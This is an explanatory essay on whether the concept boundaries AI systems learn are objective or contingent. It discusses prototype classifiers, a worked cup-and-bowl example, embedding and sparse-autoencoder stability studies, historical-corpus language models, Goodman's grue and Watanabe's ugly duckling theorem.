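# Are the concept boundaries that AI systems learn objective or contingent?

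## Concept boundaries and the argument from differing data

A concept is whatever lets a thinker or system group things together and draw inferences about the group. Someone with the concept of a bird can count both sparrows and penguins as birds and, after learning that birds have feathers, will expect an unfamiliar species of bird to have them too. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied concepts in people. Computer scientists took up the subject when they began writing human expertise into programs, and it has become more important to them since programs began learning their groupings from examples.

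A concept's extension is the set of things it applies to, and its boundary separates those things from everything else. Some boundaries are sharp. In *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, the psychologist Hampton (2024) recalls serving on a London jury that had to decide whether a man had received stolen goods. The judge gave the jury three conditions: the accused had the property, somebody had stolen it, and the accused knew it was stolen. Every case that meets all three conditions counts as receiving stolen goods, and no other case does.

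Most everyday words have less precise boundaries. As *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) notes in defining vagueness, "tall" has one clear meaning, yet there is no particular height at which a person becomes tall. Vague concepts have borderline cases, which competent users neither clearly include nor clearly exclude. When Hampton asked people whether a lift is a vehicle, 54% said it was. The items that a group disagrees on also tend to be the ones that a single person classifies differently when asked again later.

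An AI system learns its concept boundaries largely from its corpus, the text, images or other data used to train it. Two systems trained on different corpora may learn different boundaries for the same concept. Is either boundary then correct, or is each an accident of the training data?

### How a trained model can have a boundary

For a simple classifier the word "boundary" is almost literal. The model represents each item by an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that items the model treats alike lie close together. Closeness needs a measure. One that Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, sets out is a weighted sum of differences,

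d(a, b) = Σ wᵢ · |xᵢ(a) − xᵢ(b)|,

where xᵢ(a) is the value of item a on the i-th property and wᵢ is the importance of that property. A rule then cuts the space. In prototype theory, which Otsuka traces through both psychology and machine learning, each category has a central point, such as the average of its past instances, and a new item goes to the category whose centre is nearest. With ordinary straight-line distance, as *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (2017) explains, *n* prototypes divide the space into *n* convex regions, meaning that anything lying between two members of a region is also a member. The boundary is where two regions meet.

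A large language model has embeddings too, but nothing in its code explicitly separates cups from bowls. Researchers have to infer the boundary from the model's behaviour, by asking the same question about each item in a graded series and noting where the answer changes from "yes" to "no". Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, did this with whole numbers from 4 to 20, asking five chat models whether each number had one digit or two and swapping the order of the options to cancel any preference for the first. Google's Gemma switched sharply at 10, Alibaba's Qwen switched at 11 or 12, and the other three models never switched.

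Cacioli also found that in every model, the internal states for 9 and 10 were further apart than the sizes of the numbers would predict, even in the three models whose answers showed no boundary. A model can therefore have a boundary in its internal states that doesn't appear in its answers, so claims about "the model's boundary" need to specify which is meant. The exact switching points are less reliable. The study is a single-author preprint on models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and Gemma's switching point moved by more than two steps when the wording of the question changed.

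Answers also depend on context, so a boundary inferred from yes and no answers is relative to how the questions were asked. *LECAT* (2026), a framework for measuring which categories a language model has learned, therefore uses the probabilities of different completions and checks whether an association carries over to new instances and adjusts to context.

### Contingent, arbitrary and objective

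People who call a boundary "just an artefact of the data" may mean that it is contingent, arbitrary or not objective. A boundary is contingent if the learner would have drawn it elsewhere given different data, design or purposes. It is arbitrary if there is no reason to prefer it to the alternatives. It is objective if it can be right or wrong by a standard that doesn't depend on the particular learner.

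The label "Millennial" has an arbitrary boundary. The Pew Research Center ends that generation with the birth year 1996. As the course notes *When Boundaries Blur* point out, this makes a person born on 31 December 1996 a Millennial and a person born the next day a member of Generation Z. There may be good reasons to have a cut-off somewhere, but none is evident for putting it between those two days.

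Household containers show how a boundary can be contingent without being arbitrary. Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*, analysed the names that Dutch and French speakers gave to 192 pictures of bottles, boxes, tubes and the like. French separates *bouteille* from *flacon*, and Dutch has no matching division. A child who learns one language would have learned the other's boundaries in another home, which makes the boundaries contingent. But the researchers found something to be said for both systems. They scored each on

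I(M;W) − β · I(W;U),

where the first term is the information needed to turn a speaker's meanings into words, the second is the information that the words give a listener about the object, and β sets how much accuracy is worth. Lower is better. Dutch fell short of the best achievable score by 0.16 and French by 0.18, while scrambled versions of the two systems averaged 0.29 and 0.31. None of the 10,000 scrambled versions of either language did as well as the real one.

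That is a reason to prefer Dutch or French naming to a random alternative, but not to prefer one language to the other. The scrambled systems are also a weak comparison, because the researchers made them by reassigning containers to words at random. The comparison doesn't show whether moving the edge of *flacon* by a bottle or two would make the naming system any worse. The details of a partition can be arbitrary even when there are good reasons for its general layout.

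Cacioli's digit question shows that a contingent boundary can still be objectively wrong. The numeral 10 has two digits, so a model that switches at 10 is correct and one that switches at 11 or 12 is mistaken, even though different training would have moved either switching point.

The standard in this case does not depend on the models, but it does depend on people. In base eight, the second digit would appear at eight instead of ten. Similarly, the International Astronomical Union voted in 2006 to reclassify Pluto as a dwarf planet, so a model that lists Pluto as a planet today is wrong by a standard set by vote. Hampton sorts concepts by what validates them, which may be the physical and social reality that experts study, the usage of a linguistic community, or only one person's own experience. A boundary set by a community's usage is already objective in the sense defined here. Some philosophers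 require more for objectivity and look to natural kinds, which are groupings said to reflect the structure of the world and not only the interests of the classifier.

### Two classifiers and one vessel

To make the problem precise, suppose two classifiers sort vessels into cups and bowls, and each represents a vessel by its width divided by its height. Each classifier computes the average ratio for the cups in its corpus and for the bowls, then gives a new vessel the label of the nearer average. Its boundary therefore falls halfway between the two averages. The linguist William Labov ran a well-known experiment in which people named drawings of cup-like vessels of different widths, but the numbers below are made up.

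In corpus A the cups average 1.0 and the bowls 2.0, so the cut is at (1.0 + 2.0) / 2 = 1.5. In corpus B the cups average 1.2 and the bowls 2.6, so the cut is at (1.2 + 2.6) / 2 = 1.9. These cuts classify three new vessels as follows.

| Width ÷ height | A: distance to cups, to bowls | A's output | B: distance to cups, to bowls | B's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0, 1.0 | cup | 0.2, 1.6 | cup |
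| 1.7 | 0.7, 0.3 | bowl | 0.5, 0.9 | cup |
| 2.6 | 1.6, 0.6 | bowl | 1.4, 0.0 | bowl |

The classifiers disagree only about vessels between 1.5 and 1.9. Neither has malfunctioned, because each correctly applied the same rule to the examples it had. Real systems can show a similar pattern of agreement on typical cases and disagreement on less typical ones. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models which handle both images and text match human naming well for prototypical colours but diverge from it considerably for other colours.

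### Why corpora differ

What the disagreement at 1.7 amounts to depends on why the averages differ, and there are at least three possible reasons.

One possible explanation for the gap between the two cuts is chance in sampling. Suppose each corpus contains 25 cups and 25 bowls drawn at random from the same population, and the ratios within each class have a standard deviation of 0.3. The gap then has a standard error of about 0.06. The actual gap of 0.4 is nearly seven times as large, so chance would be a poor explanation here. Chance also matters less in larger samples. With 2,500 vessels of each sort, the standard error drops to about 0.006.

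The corpora may instead come from different populations of things. Corpus A might be a tea shop's catalogue and corpus B a canteen supplier's, with wide soup cups and shallow serving bowls. Both use the words in the same way but describe different vessels, so collecting more of each catalogue will not bring the averages together. Large corpora do differ in what they contain. The counts in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) work out to about 27 mentions of mugs and cups per million visual terms extracted from the image collection LAION-400M, 14 per million for LAION-2B and 23 per million for DataComp-1B. In the invented example, a different mix of cups would move the cut, but a difference in frequency alone would not, because a thousand copies of the same cups have the same average.

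The last reason is a difference in labelling customs or purposes, which can produce the averages in the example even if both corpora contain the same vessels. Suppose that seven narrow vessels average 1.0, four middling ones average 1.55 and three wide ones average 2.6. If the annotators of corpus A call only the narrow ones cups, A has seven cups averaging 1.0 and seven bowls averaging 2.0. If the annotators of corpus B call a vessel a cup when people drink from it, and people drink from the narrow and middling ones, B has eleven cups averaging 1.2 and three bowls averaging 2.6.

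Such customs cause trouble in practice. *How Well Does GPT-4V(ision) Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2023) used a dataset that labelled one picture "cup". OpenAI's GPT-4V answered "coffee cup" and the open model LLaVA answered "mug", and the evaluation counted both as wrong, though probably neither model had misperceived the object. The stakes are higher with hate speech, and *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) observes that even trained annotators disagree systematically about which texts qualify.

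### The argument from differing data

People often draw a sceptical conclusion from facts like these. For example, languages divide the same range of colours differently, and *When Boundaries Blur* concludes from this that the boundaries between colours are chosen rather than discovered. Applied to AI systems, the argument has four steps.

1. Systems trained on different corpora draw different boundaries.
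2. No corpus is privileged.
3. If equally good corpora give different boundaries, nothing beyond the corpus fixes the boundary.
4. So the boundary is arbitrary.

A defender of objectivity can resist at each step, including the last.

Different corpora might yield different boundaries only in small or badly trained systems. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "universality of learned concepts" for the thesis that all neural systems develop the same concepts at sufficient scale, perhaps only if they share an environment or a task. It lists several theories that support some form of this thesis. If the thesis holds, the disagreement at 1.7 will disappear as systems improve.

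The cup and bowl classifiers have exactly the same embedding but draw boundaries in it at different places. Such a defence must therefore establish that large models draw the same boundaries, and evidence that they come to arrange items alike would not be enough. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) raise a related worry about claims of convergence, which is that machine learning researchers usually talk about representation without an account of what determines its content.

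The claim that no corpus is privileged is a strong one if it covers every corpus and every purpose. A corpus of five vessels is worse than one of five thousand. For anyone who defers to biologists about what a fish is, a corpus that labels whales as fish is worse than one that does not. If the difference between A and B comes from chance, the two combined are better than either alone. Pooling them in equal numbers gives averages of 1.1 and 2.3 and a cut at 1.7, which is exactly where the disputed vessel falls. If the populations differ, the better corpus is the one that resembles the vessels the system will have to sort.

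The premise is most plausible where labelling customs differ. Pooling data from two groups of annotators with different customs would average the customs and produce a boundary that neither group uses. The defender has to find a basis for ranking one custom above the other, and there may be no such basis for cups.

The third step relies on a reasonable expectation, stated in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025), that neural networks should converge across architectures if they discover real patterns. The sceptic infers from a failure to converge that there is nothing to discover. But networks can fail to converge even when there is something to discover. On the epistemic theory of vagueness, which *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (2025) attributes to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, a vague word has a precise boundary that nobody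 knows. If that is right, there is a fact about whether the vessel at 1.7 is a cup, and at least one classifier has it wrong. The obvious difficulty is explaining what could have set the boundary of "cup" at one exact ratio when no speaker can detect it.

A less demanding reply comes from supervaluationism, a theory for cases in which the truth of a sentence depends on where one draws the line, as *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) describes them. On this theory, a sentence is true outright if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the line. If A's cut, B's cut and everything between them are acceptable, then it is true outright that the vessel at 1.0 is a cup and the one at 2.6 is a bowl, and only the vessel at 1.7 is unsettled. The corpora would leave only a strip of the boundary open. However, Hampton and his colleagues found no sign that such a strip has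 clean edges in people's judgments. Their participants were no more consistent in judging whether something was a clear member of a category than in judging whether it was a member at all.

Read literally, the third step is also too strong, because whoever designed the classifiers helped to fix where the boundary falls. The designer chose the ratio of width to height, the use of averages and the halfway cut, none of which is in either corpus. These choices are part of what machine-learning researchers call inductive bias, which is anything other than the data that makes a learner prefer one generalisation to another. This helps the defender only a little, because the designer's choices partly explain the boundary but do not yet provide a standard by which it could be correct.

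Even if all three premises hold, the argument still has to get from "only the corpus fixes the boundary" to "there is no reason to prefer it", and the Dutch and French containers suggest that this inference is weak. A boundary can vary with the learner's history and still serve communication better than most alternatives. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) also discusses a relevant test from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who counted a change of mind as learning only if the data support what the learner acquires. This rules out a concept that somebody gets from a bump on the head. By that test, it is reasonable to learn a cut at 1.5 from corpus A, but not a cut at 1.9.

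The sceptic can answer that this only moves the arbitrariness from the boundary to the corpus it was learned from. Whether that answer works may depend on what counts as a reason for drawing a boundary in a particular place. In *Cultural route to the emergence of linguistic categories*, simulated agents align their category boundaries on a continuum where nothing objective favours one partition over countless others. The boundaries they settle on are arbitrary, but an agent that arrives later and wants the others to understand it has a strong reason to adopt the same ones.

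## What changes when the training data change

Researchers can test the sceptic's first premise, that systems trained on different corpora draw different boundaries, by changing only the training data and comparing the resulting models. Two runs on identical data can also give different results, because training usually starts from random numbers, so researchers need to measure that variation as a baseline.

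What the studies compare also matters. Many measure similarity, or how close together a model places two items. The cup and bowl classifiers showed that boundaries can differ even when similarities are the same. A new corpus could also shift every item a little, changing all the similarities without moving any item into another category.

### Resampling the same source

Before large language models, programs commonly represented each word by an embedding, a list of perhaps a hundred numbers that an algorithm computed from the contexts in which the word appeared. Researchers compared two words by treating their embeddings as arrows and taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. By the mid-2010s, some researchers were using these similarities as evidence of how the people who wrote the training text thought.

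Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, tested how much that evidence depends on chance features of the corpus. They used six collections of documents, drawn from the sports and music sections of the *New York Times* for 2000, two Reddit forums for questions about science and history, and the opinions of two US federal appeals courts. For each collection and each of four embedding algorithms, they trained 50 models with the documents in a fixed order, 50 with the order shuffled and 50 on bootstrap samples. A bootstrap sample has as many documents as the original collection, but they are drawn at random and can repeat, so on average about 37% of the original documents are left out.

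Shuffling added little to the variation the algorithms already produced. Bootstrapping increased the variation for all four algorithms, though only slightly for one. The effect was larger in small corpora and in corpora of long documents. For example, a defendant's name may appear dozens of times in one court opinion and in no other, and a bootstrap sample keeps or loses all those repetitions together.

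Some of the changes were large. Antoniak and Mimno list the ten words nearest to "pregnancy" in seven bootstrap runs on one appeals court's opinions. The first run's list includes "viability", "abortion" and "fetus". The seventh includes "abdomen", "stepfather" and "jaw", and shares no words with the first. The list for "evolution" in the science forum changed much less. "Selection" ranked first in all seven runs, and "natural", "convergent" and "evolutionary" appeared in every list, though "human" ranked second in one run and was missing from another. The difference may have little to do with the two words, since the forum data had 331,635 short posts, the court data had 9,729 long opinions, and the two lists come from different algorithms.

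A top-ten list exaggerates small movements, because a word that drops from ninth place to eleventh disappears from it. That can't explain two lists with nothing in common. But even those lists show only which words are near "pregnancy", and all of those words could change without changing which conditions the model classifies as pregnancies. Averaging over about 20 bootstrap samples gave reliable similarities, as one would expect if chance in sampling caused the instability.

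### Changing only the random start

Large language models have many more internal parts than word embeddings, and a single artificial neuron in these models often responds to several unrelated things. To find more meaningful units, researchers use a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder.

1. Researchers run text through a finished language model and record its activations, the list of numbers **x** that the model computes at one chosen point for each word or piece of a word.
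2. An encoder converts **x** into a longer list **f**, with one entry for each of several thousand "latents". Nearly all the entries are zero, and a latent is active on a piece of text when its entry is above zero.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild **x** from the few active latents. Each latent has a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers, and the decoder adds up the active directions in proportion to their entries.
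4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ · S(**f**) small. The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations **x̂**, S is a penalty for using many latents, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.
5. Researchers read the passages on which a latent is active and describe what they have in common.

A latent that activates only on "often" and "sometimes" amounts to a category of adverbs. Many researchers hoped that these categories would match those the language model itself uses, which assumes there is a single correct list of categories.

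Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same small language model, Pythia 160M. Each had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the seed, which determines the random starting values. An algorithm then paired the latents to maximize their average similarity, once using the encoders and once using the decoders. A pair counted as shared if both methods produced it, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% in larger autoencoders trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents had no match in any of the other eight autoencoders.

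One unmatched latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would be active, so the unmatched latents weren't all noise. Its assigned partner in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words. Both autoencoders had a latent for frequency adverbs, with a similarity of 0.97. Design choices also affected the overlap, which fell as the researchers added latents, rose with longer training, and was higher in autoencoders that used an older form of the sparsity penalty.

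The language model and the training data stayed the same in this experiment, and only the autoencoders differed. The result is therefore not evidence that language models have unstable concepts, and it doesn't directly support the sceptic's first premise. But it does mean that anyone who trains autoencoders on two models and finds different latents has to rule out the seed before attributing the difference to the corpora.

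The number of latents, which the researcher chooses, also matters. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into others). The paper gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one can learn nine, one for each combination, and use only the "blue square" latent. The penalty on active latents favours the second division even though it adds no information.

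Leask and colleagues found signs in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that a set of autoencoder latents can be incomplete and that individual latents can be split into parts. An autoencoder with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close counterpart in one with 768, including a latent for the phrase "make sure". On passages containing that phrase, the smaller autoencoder's error rose by 0.59 and the larger one's by 0.29, so the smaller set was incomplete. To test whether latents could be split, the researchers trained another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, fame and Germany. These breakdowns are approximate, accounting for 55% of the variance in the directions. The researchers recommend choosing an autoencoder's size to suit the task, which would make the resulting categories contingent but not arbitrary.

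Some of this instability may be less deep than it looks. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) propose that different training runs can divide the same region of activation space into different latents, much as two surveyors can lay differently angled grids over the same field. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 with different seeds and found that a latent had, on average, about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, under a looser matching rule than Paulo and Belrose used. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable latents differed between runs but still lay within much the same region of the activation space.

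Removing the stable latents also damaged the rebuilt activations and the language model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents were active less often, and their descriptions tended to concern spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of these descriptions, compared with 11% for the stable latents. Some ambiguity may be unavoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an autoencoder trained only to rebuild its input has no reliable way to separate two features that always occur together in the data.

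*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of data instead of the seed. It compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of activations with a reference trained on 500 million. For one design on Google's Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the latents closely matched the reference at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. Yet even the autoencoder trained on the least data rebuilt the activations nearly as well as the reference. The amount of data also made little difference to how accurately a single latent could detect a concept chosen in advance. Autoencoders whose latents mostly fail to match can therefore be about equally good at detecting a concept, so a low matching score is weak evidence that the concept's boundary has moved.

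### Training on a different population

The sceptic's premise is mainly about corpora from different people, places or times. Antoniak and Mimno give a small example of how communities differ by comparing the words nearest to "marijuana" in three of their collections.

| Corpus | Nearest words to "marijuana" |
|---|---|
| *New York Times* sports pages | cocaine, procedures, smoking, testing, addiction |
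| Reddit science forum | cannabis, smoking, smoke, tobacco, THC |
| US appeals court opinions | cocaine, heroin, kilograms, crack, distribute |

The lists show which words each corpus associates with "marijuana", and associated words need not belong to the same category. "Kilograms" is near "marijuana" because courts weigh the drug, and nobody would say that marijuana is a kind of kilogram. The lists therefore don't establish that the court classes marijuana with hard drugs and the forum classes it with tobacco. The researchers warn against trusting such interpretations until resampling shows that the lists are stable, but even stable lists would only show associations. The sportswriters, forum users and judges presumably all apply the word to the same plant, so it may have the same extension in all three corpora despite its different associations.

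Historical text offers a larger contrast because people in the past classified some things differently. The 2025 study *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* is a good example.

The paper uses 250 passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, selected because they cover subjects that people now understand differently. One passage is an encyclopedia entry on beri-beri. Writers of the time often explained it as a fungal disease, but doctors now classify it as a nutritional deficiency. A model trained only on books from that decade would have good grounds for putting beri-beri in the wrong group.

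Several teams have built models of roughly this sort. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. To check the cut-off, they measured how improbable descriptions of 2,344 historical events were under the model, in bits per byte. Descriptions of events after the cut-off were less probable under this model and other period models, while the figures for the modern Llama 3.1 8B varied comparatively little across the centuries.

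The corpus clearly changed the text the model predicts, but the probabilities it assigns to events don't show whether the boundaries of its categories changed too. The comparison with Llama also doesn't isolate the effect of date, because the corpora differ in genre as well as period. Almost 98% of the historical corpus comes from digitised books in Harvard's library, whereas modern models learn largely from the web. Later information can also get into a model despite its cut-off date. Luo and colleagues note that Talkie-1930, a model meant to contain no information from after 1930, correctly identifies the US president in 1936.

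Better-controlled designs train models in the same way on text from several periods. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025) describes five models, each trained from scratch on 10 million tokens from one of five consecutive historical periods. It also describes larger existing models that were trained further on the same texts, but these carried information across periods in a way that the models trained from scratch did not. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models of pre-1918 Polish, mentions another series, TiMaGPT, with twelve English models of the same size and cut-off years between 2011 and 2022. Such a series would suit a study tracking the boundary of one category from year to year.

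*Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. When models were scored by the probability they assigned to each answer, the base version of Talkie-1930 did best in every category. Models trained mainly on recent text could do worse than random guessing at filling gaps in old passages, because they may assign a higher probability to a modern wording than to the authentic one. But training on modern text does not necessarily limit a model to modern usage. In dating, the instruction-tuned Talkie had an error of 12.6 years, while Kimi K3, a current general-purpose model, had an error of only 6.6. For a model trained on a wide range of texts, the context in the prompt may matter as much as the mix of texts in the corpus.

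Studies of speech come closer to measuring boundaries. If a model can't tell two consonants apart, it has no boundary between them. People often lose some ability to distinguish sounds that their native language doesn't use, and researchers have looked for the same effect in models. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) summarises mixed results. A model type called CPC became worse at distinguishing sounds absent from its training language when trained on clean recordings, but not when trained on noisy speech addressed to children. Two other types, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, showed no native-language effect even with clean recordings. So the language of the corpus can determine whether a boundary exists, depending on the recording quality and the model's design.

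Changing an image classifier's labels can change its categories even if the pictures stay the same. *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (Mueller, 2020) describes a standard set of 1,000 ImageNet labels that includes more than 100 types of dog but no plain "dog". A classifier trained on it has to assign an unfamiliar dog to some breed, such as Chesapeake Bay retriever. The same set has "pizza" and "bagel" but no varieties of either. Mueller examined existing classifiers and did not retrain one with different labels, but the label set clearly determines which divisions a classifier can express.

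*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* extended its English tests to nine other languages, but this changed only the language of the prompt, not the training data.

### Small shifts at a blurred edge

Even if new training data usually move a category only slightly, the change can matter a great deal, according to an argument from an online discussion of AI alignment. The model still learns basically the same cluster of cases, but the cluster has a wide, blurred edge, and each later use of the concept draws a line somewhere within that edge. Different training data could then reverse the outcome for cases near any of those lines.

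For example, a chat service's model might learn a cluster for medical advice. The operator adds a disclaimer above one degree of membership, blocks the answer above a second and calls in a nurse above a third. Each threshold creates its own borderline cases. If a slight change in the cluster had a 1% chance of reversing any one decision, and the decisions were independent, the chance of reversing at least one of a hundred decisions would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real decisions about similar cases would not be independent, so the reversals would tend to occur in groups.

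Another, more tentative part of the argument concerns the number of dimensions in which models represent things. The outermost 5% of a ball's radius contains a fraction 1 − 0.95ⁿ of its volume, where *n* is the number of dimensions. That is about 10% for a flat disc and over 99% in 100 dimensions. If cases filled a high-dimensional ball evenly, nearly all of them would therefore be close to its edge. But real cases aren't spread evenly, and closeness to a single flat cut depends only on the perpendicular distance to it. The number of cases near a given cut therefore has to be measured.

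Two further reasons seem stronger. People with slightly different versions of a concept already misunderstand each other over borderline cases, and such cases are hard to learn from data or to test. For instance, people don't agree on whether a lift is a vehicle, so answers to that question can't be marked right or wrong.

All this assumes that a category's central cases stay the same when its boundary moves. The evidence for this is good in people but thinner for AI systems. *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable* (2026) cites research in which people named colours near the centre of a category consistently but gave several different names to colours near a boundary. In AI systems, "selection" stayed next to "evolution" while lower-ranked words changed, and the stable latents in GPT-2 contributed more than the unstable ones. But neither finding is about members of a category. The tenth-nearest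 word to "evolution" isn't a borderline case of evolution, and a latent for a rare fragment of spelling isn't a borderline case of any category.

A direct test would use a graded series of items, as Cacioli did with numbers. *Sylber* (2024) does this with speech. It constructs intermediate sounds between two rhyming words that differ in one consonant, then looks for the point at which a model's representation switches from one word to the other. The switch was sharp in the paper's own model and less sharp in HuBERT. The paper compares model designs, but one could run the same test on models of a single design trained on different corpora, with several seeds for each corpus. If the switching point moved more between corpora than between seeds, while the two original words kept their labels, that would be good evidence for the pattern of stable centres and moving edges.

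At least one historical change doesn't fit the pattern. Votsis (2025), in *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations*, describes how astronomers changed which objects count as planets. Ancient astronomers counted Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, the Sun and the Moon, because all seven move against the background of the fixed stars. The modern concept keeps the first five, drops the Sun and the Moon, and adds the Earth, Uranus and Neptune. The Sun and the Moon were the most conspicuous members of the old category, not borderline ones, and astronomers removed them when they changed their theory of what a planet is.

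## Why data alone cannot fix a boundary

The cup and bowl classifiers disagreed because they learned from different corpora, but two classifiers can also disagree after learning from the same corpus. Suppose that half the cups in corpus A have a width-to-height ratio of 0.8 and half have 1.2, while half the bowls have 1.6 and half have 2.4. The averages are still 1.0 and 2.0, so the original rule still puts the boundary at 1.5. Another designer might measure distances in standard deviations because the bowls vary twice as much as the cups. That rule puts the boundary where (x − 1.0) / 0.2 = (2.0 − x) / 0.4, which is at about 1.33. Both boundaries label every vessel in the corpus correctly, as does any other boundary between 1.2 and 1.6.

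Many boundaries fit any finite set of examples, so a learner needs an inductive bias to select one. Philosophers and computer scientists have proved several versions of this, and their results can seem to support the sceptical view that learned boundaries are arbitrary.

### Counting the concepts that fit

In the simplest machine-learning sense, a concept is a rule that accepts some items and rejects the rest. If items differ in *n* yes-or-no attributes, there are 2ⁿ kinds of item. A rule can accept or reject each kind, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible concepts. Three attributes, such as having a handle, being wide and being ceramic, allow 8 kinds of vessel and 2⁸ = 256 concepts. Five attributes allow 32 kinds of vessel and over four billion concepts.

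Each new labelled example rules out half the remaining concepts. After seeing five of the eight kinds of vessel, a learner still has 2³ = 8 concepts that fit. Four of these include any given unseen kind and four exclude it, because each concept that includes it can be paired with one that differs only in excluding it. This even split holds for any number of attributes and examples. A learner that gives all concepts equal weight therefore has no basis for guessing about anything it hasn't seen.

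In *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a larger example, adapted from a textbook, in which a learner must work out which days are good for tennis. The sky can be sunny, cloudy or rainy, and temperature, humidity and wind have two values each. This makes 24 kinds of day and 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible concepts. Yudkowsky also considers a learner limited to rules that, for each attribute, either require one particular value or ignore it. Only 109 concepts have that form, including the one that excludes all days.

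The learner sees two good days, both sunny, warm and humid, one with strong wind and one with weak. It also sees one bad day, which was rainy, cold and humid with strong wind. These three days leave the unrestricted learner with 2,097,152 possible concepts and the restricted learner with six. All six reject every cold day without sun. The restricted learner has seen only one of the eight kinds of such day, so the format of its rules settled the other seven. The format also excludes "sunny or warm", which fits the data.

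In this example the format eliminated more than 16 million concepts before any data arrived, and the data then eliminated 103. Yudkowsky concludes that learning is "nearly all inductive bias". He recommends a bias toward simple boundaries around dense clusters of cases. But whether a boundary is simple depends on the language used to describe it, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed with an invented colour word.

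### Grue and Quine's reply

*Goodman's new riddle of induction* defines an object as "grue" if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. If people have observed a thousand emeralds and all were green, then all were also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well but imply different colours for the next emerald.

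"Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a time, but only to someone who starts with "green" and "blue". Goodman showed this with a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue and observed before now, or green and not observed before now. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if observed before now, and otherwise bleen", so "green" would seem contrived to them for the same reason. Goodman preferred "green" because people have used it in many more past predictions, which makes the preference depend on the history of a language.

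Classifiers face the same problem. A rule that sets the boundary at 1.5 for vessels in corpus A and at 1.9 for all other vessels makes no mistakes on corpus A. Nobody would build such a classifier, but the corpus contains no evidence against it.

Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, connected the puzzle to an "innate flair" for natural kinds, a sense of which things are alike that learners start with. The entry *Natural kind* quotes his example of an animal that, after being rewarded for responding to a red circle, responds more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. If all stimuli seemed equally similar, the animal could never form a habit. In a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine adds that natural selection presumably produced this sense, insofar as it fits the regularities of nature well enough for people's expectations to succeed. He also thought that people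 improve on it as they grow up, and that science eventually replaces it with theory-based standards of similarity.

This is a good explanation of why people use "green", and it gives some reason to think that their sense of similarity is better than a random one. An animal that grouped poisonous berries with edible ones would have left fewer descendants. But evolution can't rule out every version of "grue", because it has only tested a sense of similarity on past cases. If the changeover date in the definition is still in the future, ancestors who sorted by "grue" would have picked the same berries as ancestors who sorted by "green".

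### The ugly duckling theorem

Counting the properties that two things share cannot replace an innate sense of similarity if every possible property counts equally, as Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s. He named his theorem after Hans Christian Andersen's ugly duckling because, when properties are counted this way, the duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

Three objects are enough to prove it. A property can be treated as the group of objects that have it. Each object is either in a group or out of it, so there are 2³ = 8 possible groups.

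| Group | Includes both swans | Includes swan 1 and duckling | Includes swan 2 and duckling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | no | no |
| Swan 1 | no | no | no |
| Swan 2 | no | no | no |
| Duckling | no | no | no |
| Swan 1, swan 2 | yes | no | no |
| Swan 1, duckling | no | yes | no |
| Swan 2, duckling | no | no | yes |
| All three | yes | yes | yes |

With three objects, every pair shares exactly two groups. A group that contains a given pair can include or omit each of the other objects, so with *n* objects every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² groups. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) states the theorem for any *n*.

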